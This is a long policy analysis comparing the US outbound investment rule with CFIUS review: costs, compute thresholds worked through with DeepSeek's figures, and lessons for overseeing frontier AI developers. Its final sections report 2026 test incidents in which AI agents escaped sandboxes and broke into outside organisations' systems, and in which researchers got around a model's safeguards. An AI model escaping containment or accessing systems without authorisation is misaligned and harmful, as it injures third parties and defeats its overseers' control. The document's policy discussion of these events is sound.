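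The outbound programme received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, or about 57 a year. CFIUS received 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025, about six times that annual rate, although some may have been refilings.

The two figures measure different things. A CFIUS filing can concern a harmless deal whose parties want a safe harbour. An investor normally submits an outbound notification after deciding that the deal is covered but lawful. The 57 therefore leave out deals that investors checked and found to be outside the rule, and deals they dropped because the rule banned them or because they couldn't tell how it applied. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, counts private parties' costs of applying the law as well as the government's, and on that view each of those checks is a case.

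Treasury had planned for many more reports. The commercial database PitchBook listed about 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum science between 2021 and 2023, or 106 a year. Because the data were incomplete, Treasury tripled the yearly average to 318 for its cost estimate. It also assumed that every deal would need a notification, which it called a theoretical upper bound.

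The actual rate is 18 percent of that upper bound and about half of the original average. A shortfall was likely, since the 106 included deals that the rule would ban or not cover. But the figures are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from those deals, from a fall in American investment, or from investors who failed to report.

### What the government spends

The Treasury Department's budget documents contain much more about CFIUS than about the outbound programme. The CFIUS figures below come from the department's budget summary *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, and the outbound figures come from its *FY 2027 Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses Summary of Capital Investments*. All years are fiscal years, which begin in October.

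| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS resources | $45.2 million | $46.3 million | $46.5 million |
| Part expected from filing fees | $21 million | $21 million | $21 million |
| CFIUS staff (full-time equivalents) | 123 | 138 | 138 |
| Outbound computer systems | $7.7 million | $5.0 million | $3.8 million |

The outbound systems cost about $16.5 million in total, according to the table, which is roughly what Treasury expected. It had forecast $4 million to $8 million to build them and $2 million to $3 million a year to run them, or $10 million to $17 million over three years.

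But with so few notifications, each one is expensive. Treasury's spending on outbound computer systems for 2025 and 2026 is nearly $127,000 per notification. The 2025 CFIUS budget is about $130,000 for each of that year's 347 filings, and it also covers monitoring old agreements and looking for unreported deals. The comparison is rough, because the outbound systems may do more than receive forms and would cost little more if the number of notifications tripled. Still, self-assessment has large fixed costs for the government too, and its cost per case looks low only when many investors use it.

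Staff costs are harder to compare. According to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Dept Finalizes Outbound Investment Security Program*, a new Office of Global Transactions runs the outbound programme. Treasury expected to spend less than $2 million on personnel in fiscal 2024, before the rule took effect, and gave no estimate of enforcement costs after that.

The COINS Act authorised $150 million a year for the programme, more than three times the CFIUS budget, but Congress must still appropriate the money. The Treasury Department's *Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses* lists a separate budget line for CFIUS but none for the outbound programme. Treasury requested a total increase of $13.7 million for its headquarters offices in 2027, less than a tenth of the authorised sum. Unless Treasury is moving a great deal of money from other work, the programme will have far less than Congress authorised,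 just as it takes on advisory opinions and a systematic search for unreported deals.

CFIUS gets much of its money from the companies that use it. The fee for a notice rises with the value of the deal, up to $300,000 for deals worth $750 million or more, while a declaration is free. The $335 million stake that G42 planned to buy in Cerebras would fall in the $150,000 band. OpenOMB's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States Fund*, a record of how the White House budget office released the money, lists $13.1 million in fees already collected and $7.9 million still expected in one year.

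The government therefore expects fees to cover about 45 percent of these CFIUS costs. The true share is probably lower, because the budget includes only $5 million for all the other member agencies, whose staff do much of the analysis and monitoring. The outbound rule has no filing fee, so taxpayers pay the government's whole cost of running it.

### Approvals that take years to supervise

An official who clears a deal without conditions has usually finished with it. A mitigation agreement creates work for as long as it lasts. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions in 2025 and adopted a similar number, including some short-term conditions on abandoned deals. If the total stays steady at 234 and about 23 end each year, the average one lasts

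234 ÷ 23 ≈ 10 years.

Conditions vary widely around this average, with some expiring within months and others lasting as long as the buyer owns the company. But on this estimate, even if the committee negotiated no new agreements, officials would still be supervising old ones in the 2030s.

Suppose two agencies monitored each agreement and each spent 100 hours a year on it, reading reports, answering questions and occasionally visiting a site. The 234 agreements would then take 46,800 hours a year, the work of about 26 full-time officials. The real figure may be lower, given that there were 40 site visits in 2025, but CFIUS would then be saving money by checking less.

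Companies also pay for much of the supervision, including staff training, security officers and outside auditors. The outbound rule creates almost none of this continuing work. An investor that reports a deal must keep the records for ten years and correct any errors it discovers, but neither the investor nor Treasury has to supervise the Chinese company.

### The investor's bill

Treasury's economic analysis of the outbound rule divides the investor's work into three tasks.

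| Task | Hours per deal | Annual cost for 318 deals |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the rule | 10 | $0.7–0.9 million |
| Extra due diligence and records | 0–40 | $0–3.7 million |
| Preparing a notification | 50 | $3.5–4.6 million |
| Total | 60–100 | $4.2–9.2 million |

This comes to between $13,000 and $29,000 per deal. Treasury valued an hour at $221 to $290, using averages for managers and lawyers. The higher figure is the average of a manager's hourly cost and $392, the average lawyer's rate in Washington in 2023. Specialists at large law firms often charge much more. If they did all 100 hours at $1,000 an hour, the bill would be $100,000.

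One commenter said the impact would be at least ten times Treasury's first estimate, or between $28 million and $61 million a year. Treasury rejected that figure because the commenter gave no data to support it. It did raise the assumed number of deals by half, but left the hours and pay rates unchanged.

Another objection was that Treasury's cost estimate left out deals the rule doesn't cover. An investor has to investigate a company to learn that the rule doesn't apply, and it may keep the evidence in case Treasury asks questions later. Treasury acknowledged this but declined to add the cost, because investors already study companies before buying into them. That reasoning is fair for ownership records and financial accounts, but less convincing for the amount of computation used to train an AI model, which an investor might otherwise have no reason to ask about.

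The omitted cost could easily exceed the cost of the notifications. If investors spent ten extra hours on each of 1,000 deals that turned out not to be covered by the rules, the cost at Treasury's higher hourly rate would be $2.9 million. The 57 notified deals would cost about $1.7 million at the highest estimate of $29,000 each.

Treasury was also too quick to dismiss the cost of lawful deals that investors abandon. It argued that this cost must be nominal, because an investor who expected a much better return from the deal than from an alternative would pay for the due diligence. That holds if legal bills are the investor's only worry, but fear of a fine can make an investor give up a profit much larger than those bills.

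The burden also falls more heavily on small deals. The U.S. Department of the Treasury expected the rule to affect mainly large institutions, but it has since received notifications from individual investors and entrepreneurs as well as banks and venture capital firms. An expense of $29,000 is trivial on a $75 million deal, but it would have been almost a third of the $92,478 investment that led to the Amidi fine. The proposed $50,000 exemption would spare the smallest deals but would not have covered that one.

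Large investors have complaints too. A fund group's letter to Treasury on the programme's first six months stressed the need for "operationally feasible rules", according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*. WilmerHale expects the October 2026 proposal to increase the obligations of investors, funds and financial institutions, and one of the firm's partners told the Associated Press that it would require "more substantial compliance programs".

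A flat ban on investment in Chinese AI could raise or lower investors' costs. Investors would no longer have to find out how much computation a Chinese developer used, so checking an obvious AI company would be quicker. But they would have to look for AI, and for Chinese control, in many more companies. In 2024 Treasury considered covering the entire AI sector regardless of the system's use, but rejected the idea because it expected a significantly greater economic impact.

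### Fees, lawyers and waiting

Parties to a CFIUS review pay lawyers to prepare the filing, answer questions, and sometimes negotiate conditions. Delay also costs them money. If a foreign buyer keeps $100 million ready for three months and earns 2 percentage points a year less on it than it otherwise could, the delay costs $500,000, compared with a filing fee of $75,000 for a deal of that size. If the parties withdraw and refile, and the case takes another three months, that $500,000 doubles. Meanwhile, the target may lose employees or customers who do not want to wait for the outcome.

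Most of the parties who pay these costs have harmless deals, though they get a safe harbour in return. An outbound investor bears the legal risk instead, and Treasury's estimate doesn't include that risk.

### Whether self-assessment is really cheaper

Defenders of the outbound rule can point out that an official review would add costs without removing many of the investor's own. A fund would still have to investigate the start-up to describe it to a committee, and officials would then examine the same facts. When a deal's status is obvious, self-assessment saves the cost of that second examination.

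How much self-assessment saves the government depends on how many investors would otherwise file for review. At the CFIUS average of about $130,000 per case, reviewing 57 deals a year would cost $7.4 million, slightly less than Treasury spent on computer systems for its outbound investment program in 2025. Reviewing 318 would cost $41 million. If cautious investors also filed hundreds of deals that turned out to be unrestricted, bringing the total to 1,000, the cost would be $130 million. An outbound committee might cost less per case because it would probably have fewer agreements to monitor, but it would need a way to screen out obvious cases.

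Treasury's reasoning suggests that there are many deals whose coverage is unclear. When it refused to offer advisory opinions in 2024, it said the "complexity and volume of potential transactions" would make them an inefficient use of the office's resources. Yet in the same document's economic analysis, it predicted a "relatively modest volume" of covered deals. Both statements can be true if many more investors have to check whether the rule covers them than turn out to be covered. But Treasury left out the costs of investors who check and find they are not covered, so its low estimate of private costs is probably too low. Advisory opinions, which Congress has now ordered, will move some of the checking back to officials.

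## Expertise: who must understand the technology, and how fast the line goes out of date

Anyone who controls investment in AI must be able to tell an important AI company from an ordinary one. Under the outbound rule, officials need the expertise to do this when they write the definitions, and investors need some of it each time they examine a company. CFIUS members need it in every case, because no definition settles the answer.

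Investors sometimes know more about the technology than officials do. A venture fund that specialises in AI may employ engineers who can read a start-up's technical papers and question its founders about them. The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024) told Treasury that many American companies already had sophisticated systems to check that their investments did not advance sensitive technologies. But the fund also wants the deal to go ahead, and a wealthy family making its first investment in China may have nobody who can check the figures.

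### Estimating training compute

The current rule uses training compute as a rough measure of how capable an AI system is. An investment in a Chinese company is notifiable if training the company's system took more than 10^23 operations, and prohibited if it took more than 10^25, regardless of what the system is for.

Developers rarely publish the total, but outsiders can often estimate it. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a little shorter than an average English word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So

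training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, a week before the outbound rule took effect. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

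6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is 33 times the reporting threshold and a third of the threshold for a ban. On compute alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek and reported the deal afterwards. But the ban would still have applied if, for example, DeepSeek had intended the model for military use. An investor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would have got 6 × 10^25 and dropped a lawful deal.

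DeepSeek also published its chip time, about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 10 billion seconds. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have averaged 330 trillion operations a second, about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so the chip time is consistent with the operation count.

Whether the rule would ban investment in DeepSeek depended on the compute threshold Treasury chose. In 2024 Treasury was considering 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Outbound Investment Regulations*, and lower thresholds, from 10^23 to 10^25, for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. At 10^24, the rule would have banned investment in DeepSeek because of V3. At 10^26, DeepSeek could have used 30 times as much compute and investors would still only have had to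 notify Treasury. Nothing special happens to a model at 10^25 operations, so officials had to judge roughly where the worrying models began while models were changing quickly.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, roughly the time between January 2025, when the outbound rule took effect, and March 2027, when its replacement is due. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 in March 2027 would allow models about as capable as those a threshold of 10^26 would have allowed in January 2025.

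The estimate uses data up to 2023 and measures how well models predict text, so it is too rough for setting a legal threshold. But it suggests that Treasury would have to revisit the threshold every year or two just to keep covering models of the same ability.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips improve, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, including some whose models are far behind the best. Officials who fear any model that could help someone design a weapon should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while those who want to cover only the few leading developers should raise it as everybody trains larger models.

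DeepSeek's next model, R1, shows that ability can change a lot with little additional training compute. The company released R1 in January 2025, having built it from V3 largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. R1 solved about 80 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, compared with 39 percent for V3. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, 5 percent of what V3 had taken. Under the compute test, an investment in the company would have been notifiable both before and after R1's release.

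Some of the improvement came from computation done when the model is used. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and every extra token takes computation. This computation does not count as training compute, so a company can get better answers from a model by using more computation on each one, without moving closer to the threshold.

DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's answers, a form of distillation. One of them, built on a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 73 percent on the same examination. Treasury counts both models' training, but the total would still have been below the level for a ban. Alibaba's model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and adding V3 and a small amount for the reinforcement learning gives about 7 × 10^24.

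An investor can still learn something from how much compute a company has used. A company that has never used more than 10^21 operations is unlikely to have a leading general-purpose model, unless it has copied or adapted somebody else's. Compute separates small developers from very large ones reasonably well, but it works badly for developers within a factor of ten of each other, which are the ones a threshold has to sort.

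### What an investor can find out

DeepSeek disclosed more than most developers do. It published V3's parameters, so anyone can count them, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens. In September 2025 Alibaba announced that its Qwen3-Max model had more than a trillion parameters and had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not disclose how many parameters the model uses per token.

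Suppose an American fund considers a private Chinese company that has published the same two figures. If the company's model uses 40 billion parameters per token, training took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations and the fund only has to report the deal. If it uses 50 billion, training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and the rule bans the deal. Both parameter counts would be plausible for a model of that size, and nobody could tell from the announcement which was correct.

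A private investor can at least ask for training logs or computing bills. A start-up that needs the money has a reason to provide them, but it may also be tempted to mislead the investor to save the deal. Someone at the fund therefore has to be able to tell whether the logs are complete, including whether they cover reinforcement learning and any larger model that supplied training data.

Such gaps matter much less when a company is far from the threshold. The true figure for V3 would have to be three times the estimate before the ban applied. The fund can usually stop investigating once it has shown that no reasonable assumption would change the answer.

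### A ban on investing in any AI developer

Treasury's October 2026 proposal would drop the thresholds and ban investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system". The draft uses this term for AI in general, not just for machines more intelligent than people. According to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026), Treasury took the term from an executive order of 29 September, in which President Trump renamed AI as super intelligence. Rhodium Group says the definition covers, among other things, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

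The change would matter most for companies well below the current ban's threshold. The following examples assume the company has the required ties to China and no exception applies.

| What the Chinese company does | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Develops a military targeting system of any size | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trains a general-purpose model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
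| Develops warehouse robots that run on a small model | Notifiable if this counts as "control of robotic systems" | Prohibited |
| Trains a small shopping assistant with 10^22 operations | Not covered | Prohibited |
| Runs restaurants and buys its AI software from others | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the draft would keep adversaries from using American investment "to develop critical technologies that threaten U.S. national security", Stan reports. That explains why Treasury wants to control AI investment, but a lower threshold would serve the same purpose. Rhodium Group gives a more specific reason for the change, which it attributes to a recognition that AI is advancing far too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

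This is a good reason to stop relying on one number but a weaker reason to ban everything, because Treasury could update the threshold regularly or combine it with other signs of capability, such as test results. Either would require technical staff who keep up with the field, and Treasury would have to propose each change and take comments on it. A flat ban would spare officials most of that work.

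Supporters of a broad ban can also argue that money helps a Chinese AI company whatever its size. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up militarily useful capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can. A start-up that makes shopping assistants today could use its engineers and chips for something else next year. The current rule mostly does not apply when a company changes direction after the deal closes, so a broad ban would block some investments that cannot be reversed under the current rule.

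The main objection is that most companies developing AI do not threaten national security. An American could no longer put $1 million into a Chinese maker of fruit-picking robots, even though the investment would probably have little military value. In 2024 USCBC warned that Treasury's first draft would place "undue impediments on companies' ability to conduct global business". That draft still had thresholds for AI, so the complaint applies more strongly to this one.

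Critics could add that Congress seems to have intended finer distinctions. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), the COINS Act authorises the Treasury Secretary to set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable technology in five sectors, including AI. The wording permits these parameters but does not obviously require them, so this is more an argument about good policy than proof that the ban would be unlawful.

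Treasury would also lose a source of information. The roughly 100 notifications it had received by October 2026 concerned chips and AI, and officials learned something from each one about which companies Americans were funding. Investors would stop filing notifications for ordinary AI deals, because those deals would be illegal. Officials would then know less about the market if they ever wanted to return to a narrower rule.

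Officials could have learned about biotechnology in the same way. Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to start by requiring notifications for biotechnology investments, because earlier officials had been reluctant to control a field when they did not know how to define its sensitive parts. Treasury instead proposed broad bans, mostly without technical parameters. WilmerHale explains that the bans would cover companies that use biological systems to produce pharmaceutical compounds, including vaccines. According to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, Treasury's stated concerns include biological weapons and the security of American supply chains. Many drug companies, however, have little to do with biological weapons.

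The ban on AI investment excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American could still buy shares in a large listed Chinese company that trains frontier models, while a fund could not back a small private one that makes farm robots. This exclusion makes some sense if officials care most about the advice and introductions that come with private investment, but it also means the ban doesn't track how advanced a company's AI is.

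### How many harmless deals is a simpler line worth?

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 Chinese AI start-ups seek American investment, and that investment in 50 of them would harm American security. A good technical test blocks 40 of the 50 and wrongly blocks 30 of the others. A flat ban blocks all 50, along with the 950 harmless ones. Moving from the test to the ban stops 10 more harmful deals but also blocks 920 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful deal is worth losing 92 harmless ones.

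If nobody updates the technical test, and after two years it catches only 20 of the 50 harmful deals, the flat ban stops 30 more than the test does. The number of harmless deals the ban blocks for each extra harmful one it stops falls to about 31. A government that cannot keep a threshold current therefore has a better case for a flat ban than one that can. Nobody has published real figures for such a calculation. People who fear a military contest with China will accept blocking many more harmless deals than those who think most Chinese start-ups are just businesses.

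Even a flat ban requires some expertise. Investors would still have to decide whether a company "develops" AI. A chain of clinics that buys a finished diagnostic model probably doesn't, but one that retrains the model on its own patients' scans might. The proposal would also rely on detailed technical categories for chips, including high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) and optical components for data centres. Treasury borrows a classification from the export control list for some biotechnology equipment, so it can use another agency's technical work without repeating it.

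### Whether a committee would know more

A committee doesn't have to wait for a new regulation when the technology changes. Officials reviewing DeepSeek in January 2025 could have looked at R1's test results, its engineers and its access to chips, and given the compute estimate little weight. They could also have asked whether an American investor would bring anything besides money. But they would have needed colleagues who understood why R1 was important, preferably before it became major news.

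CFIUS draws its specialists mainly from its member agencies. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories, and Commerce employs engineers who classify technology for export control. The committee can also involve other parts of government, such as the Department of Health and Human Services. This range matters because an expert on jet engines would be little help in reviewing a company that trains language models. In 2025, CFIUS reviewed 166 transactions, including refilings, that involved American critical technology companies.

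Treasury added its own technical branch, the Office of Research and Analysis, in 2025. CFIUS describes the office's staff as scientists, engineers and data experts who work on reviews and investigations of foreign investments. Case officers should be able to ask them about an unfamiliar method in a filing instead of going to another agency. The office could plausibly advise on outbound investment too, since it belongs to the same part of Treasury that issued the outbound proposal, but its stated job concerns foreign investment in the United States.

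Finding qualified staff may be harder than creating the office. According to CFIUS, its member agencies worked through "considerable staffing shortages" in 2025. They recruit at universities and use direct-hire authority, which lets them skip parts of the usual federal hiring process. This makes hiring faster but does little about pay. Most federal salary scales stop at around $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

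CFIUS probably doesn't need the researchers who earn those salaries. An engineer who can follow a technical paper, estimate training compute and recognise an evasive answer could handle much of the work. Keeping that engineer up to date is harder, since someone who left the field in 2023 would have missed most of the shift towards reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The committee could rotate in staff from universities and companies, but people who expect to return to an AI company may have a financial interest in the cases they review.

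An outbound committee would also find it harder than CFIUS does to question a company's engineers and check their answers on site. A Chinese start-up that badly wanted the money might cooperate, but its government could forbid it to. For a company such as DeepSeek, the committee would often have only published figures and whatever the intelligence agencies could add.

Outsiders can at least find the mistakes in a published threshold. Anyone with DeepSeek's technical report can repeat the compute estimate and argue that Treasury set the threshold in the wrong place. CFIUS, with limited exceptions, must by law keep confidential what the parties tell it and even the fact that they filed. So an outside engineer can't point out that the committee misunderstood a company's technology, and the next buyer can't learn from the error.

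### The missing evidence on the committee's judgement

CFIUS publishes how many cases it handles, how long they take and how they end, but readers cannot tell from these figures whether its technical judgements are right. A high clearance rate could mean that most deals are safe or that officials miss dangers. An investigation could run long because the analysis is careful or because nobody involved understands the product.

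Some of the committee's mistakes may never become visible. If it blocks a harmless purchase, nobody sees what the buyer would have done with the company, and if it clears a dangerous one, the technology may leak without anyone tracing the leak to the deal. Intelligence agencies may know of such cases, but people arguing publicly for committee review cannot rely on records that the public has never seen.

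The government could still test the committee's judgement without publishing secrets. Reviewers with security clearances could take a sample of AI and chip deals that CFIUS cleared five years earlier and find out what happened to the technology. The government could also give the same old files to two teams of specialists, working separately, and ask each whether the deal posed a serious risk. If they disagreed on a third of the files, at least a sixth of their answers would be wrong, because one team must be mistaken on each of those files. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the answers were right, since both teams could make the same mistakes.

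The outbound rule is also unproven. Treasury has not shown that companies above the rule's compute threshold were more dangerous than those just below it, and DeepSeek is a reason to doubt that they were. But outsiders could discover this problem from public figures within weeks of the rule taking effect, whereas a similar misjudgement by CFIUS could stay confidential for years.

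## What carries over to the oversight of frontier AI developers

When a foreign buyer acquires an American sensor maker, the law can apply a test on the date the parties sign or the date the deal closes. Frontier AI development has no comparable date. A company trains a model for months, improves it through reinforcement learning, tests it, lets its own engineers use it, shows it to a few partners, sells access to the public and then keeps updating it. Any of these steps can change what the model can do, so a decision officials make at one step may be out of date by the next.

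The safe harbour is hard to copy for AI because a model can change soon after it is cleared. A company is much the same the day after CFIUS clears its purchase, but a model cleared in March might be on sale in May under the same name with far better hacking ability. The regulator would then have to decide whether the clearance still covered it.

Frontier AI oversight would also cover far fewer companies than CFIUS does. CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025 from a wide range of buyers. By May 2026, only five developers had agreed to government testing before release, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes them as every major frontier lab in the country. Because these developers make many decisions, the same officials would deal with the same few companies repeatedly. The officials could learn how each company works, but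 they would also know which decisions would hurt a company they disliked. Kaplow's break-even argument gives no clear answer here, because each new model may raise a question that the last one did not.

The danger can also arise before anyone buys or releases anything, so a check just before release can't prevent attacks by models still in testing. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test.

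Other differences make oversight easier. An outbound investor has to ask a start-up in Shenzhen for its training logs, whereas a developer has its own. American inspectors can reach the offices and staff of the leading American developers. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose parameters the public has already downloaded.

### Rules that developers apply to themselves

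Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model calculates the model's training compute itself. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may apply the same duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

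A mistake in setting the European threshold does less harm than one in the American outbound rule, which uses the same number for a ban. If the number is too low, the developer of a harmless model has some extra work under the European rule, which it can ask the Commission to lift, while an American investor loses the deal.

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The New York figures below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

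| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main trigger | 10^25 training operations | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
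| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The American ones leave even more to the company than the outbound rule does. An investor applies a test that Treasury wrote, while a developer in California writes much of the test itself. The developer publishes a framework for judging and limiting catastrophic risks, and the law requires it to follow that framework.

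Critics object that this lets companies set their own standards. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. A defender can reply that officials do not yet know which standards to set, and that published frameworks give them approaches to compare and later copy. That is a fair argument for starting this way, but it weakens over time and does little to address a company that fully complies with a weak framework it wrote itself.

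A developer that sells worldwide also has to apply several triggers at once, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions. Compute thresholds become outdated too, so in a May 2026 letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a financial test instead. It would cover developers that spend $100 million a year on computation for training frontier models, or that earn $500 million from AI. It would count affiliated companies together so that a developer couldn't avoid the test by splitting itself up.

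### The agents that escaped

The July incidents led to the first enforcement test of the European rules. The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

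Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that its agent was in an internal test when it broke out, and that the exception for real-world testing is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, which nobody intended here. The Commission could answer that an agent inside another company's computers is plainly in the real world, whatever its developer intended.

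The answer might also depend on whether each company was already selling the model it was testing, since the exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market. That would be an odd way to decide the matter, because the victim of the attack suffers the same damage either way.

European lawmakers wrote the exemption to leave researchers alone, and it probably looked harmless because a model in a laboratory seemed unlikely to hurt anyone outside. A committee would not necessarily have done better. Parties can argue that a matter falls outside a committee's jurisdiction, as in the Cerebras case, and a committee that could review only releases would have had no authority over a test.

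A better rule would depend on what the model did instead of the stage it had reached. It could require developers to report any case in which their model entered a computer without permission, whether or not the model had been released. Even California's law, which covers some risks from internal use, might miss such a case. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model, but only where someone dies or is injured. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If an agent only stole a company's files, the incident might fit neither description.

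Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December 2026 and could open formal cases that month. Until the Commission decides, developers have to guess whether their internal tests fall under the Act.

### Testing by agreement

The closest US equivalent to case-by-case review is voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026.

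On 2 June 2026, President Trump added a second channel through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides how strong a model's cyberattack capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly avoids mandatory licensing.

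Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't apply this test themselves. The White House finished the rest of the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen a preview, while open-source developers were largely left out. The Known Investor Program also favours insiders, but Treasury at least published its proposed criteria.

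A developer that lets the government test its model gets no protection comparable to the CFIUS safe harbour, so it has less reason to take part if it expects bad results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also act without an agreement. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. The episode reportedly began when Amazon researchers found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury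 Secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The technical evidence isn't public, so the officials may have been right about the danger. But they had the discretion of a committee like CFIUS without having to follow its procedure. CFIUS would have had to analyse the risk before asking for conditions, and it would probably have looked for a narrower measure than a worldwide shutdown.

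Their legal authority is also in doubt. Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) that the administration could not make developers submit models for vetting. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order. CFIUS can't require vetting under its own authority, because it reviews foreign investment, and an American company that releases its own model has not sold anyone a stake. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) placed CFIUS review among the less promising of those authorities.

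### Proposals for a review body

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed licensing for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Congress never enacted the proposal. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training and obtain a licence before release. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), lists an interagency committee modelled on CFIUS as one option for that body. The body would have considered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It could have licensed a low-risk model for anyone to download and restricted a riskier one to vetted customers.

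Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy, also above 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Rasser wants a new agency with 30 days to review a model before release, and a 72-hour procedure for emergencies. The agency's remedies would range from a patch and monitoring for a minor flaw to a temporary restriction for a serious one.

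Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes this design as reasonable. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. An industry-funded body could pay its engineers better than a federal office can, but it would depend on funding from the companies it examined.

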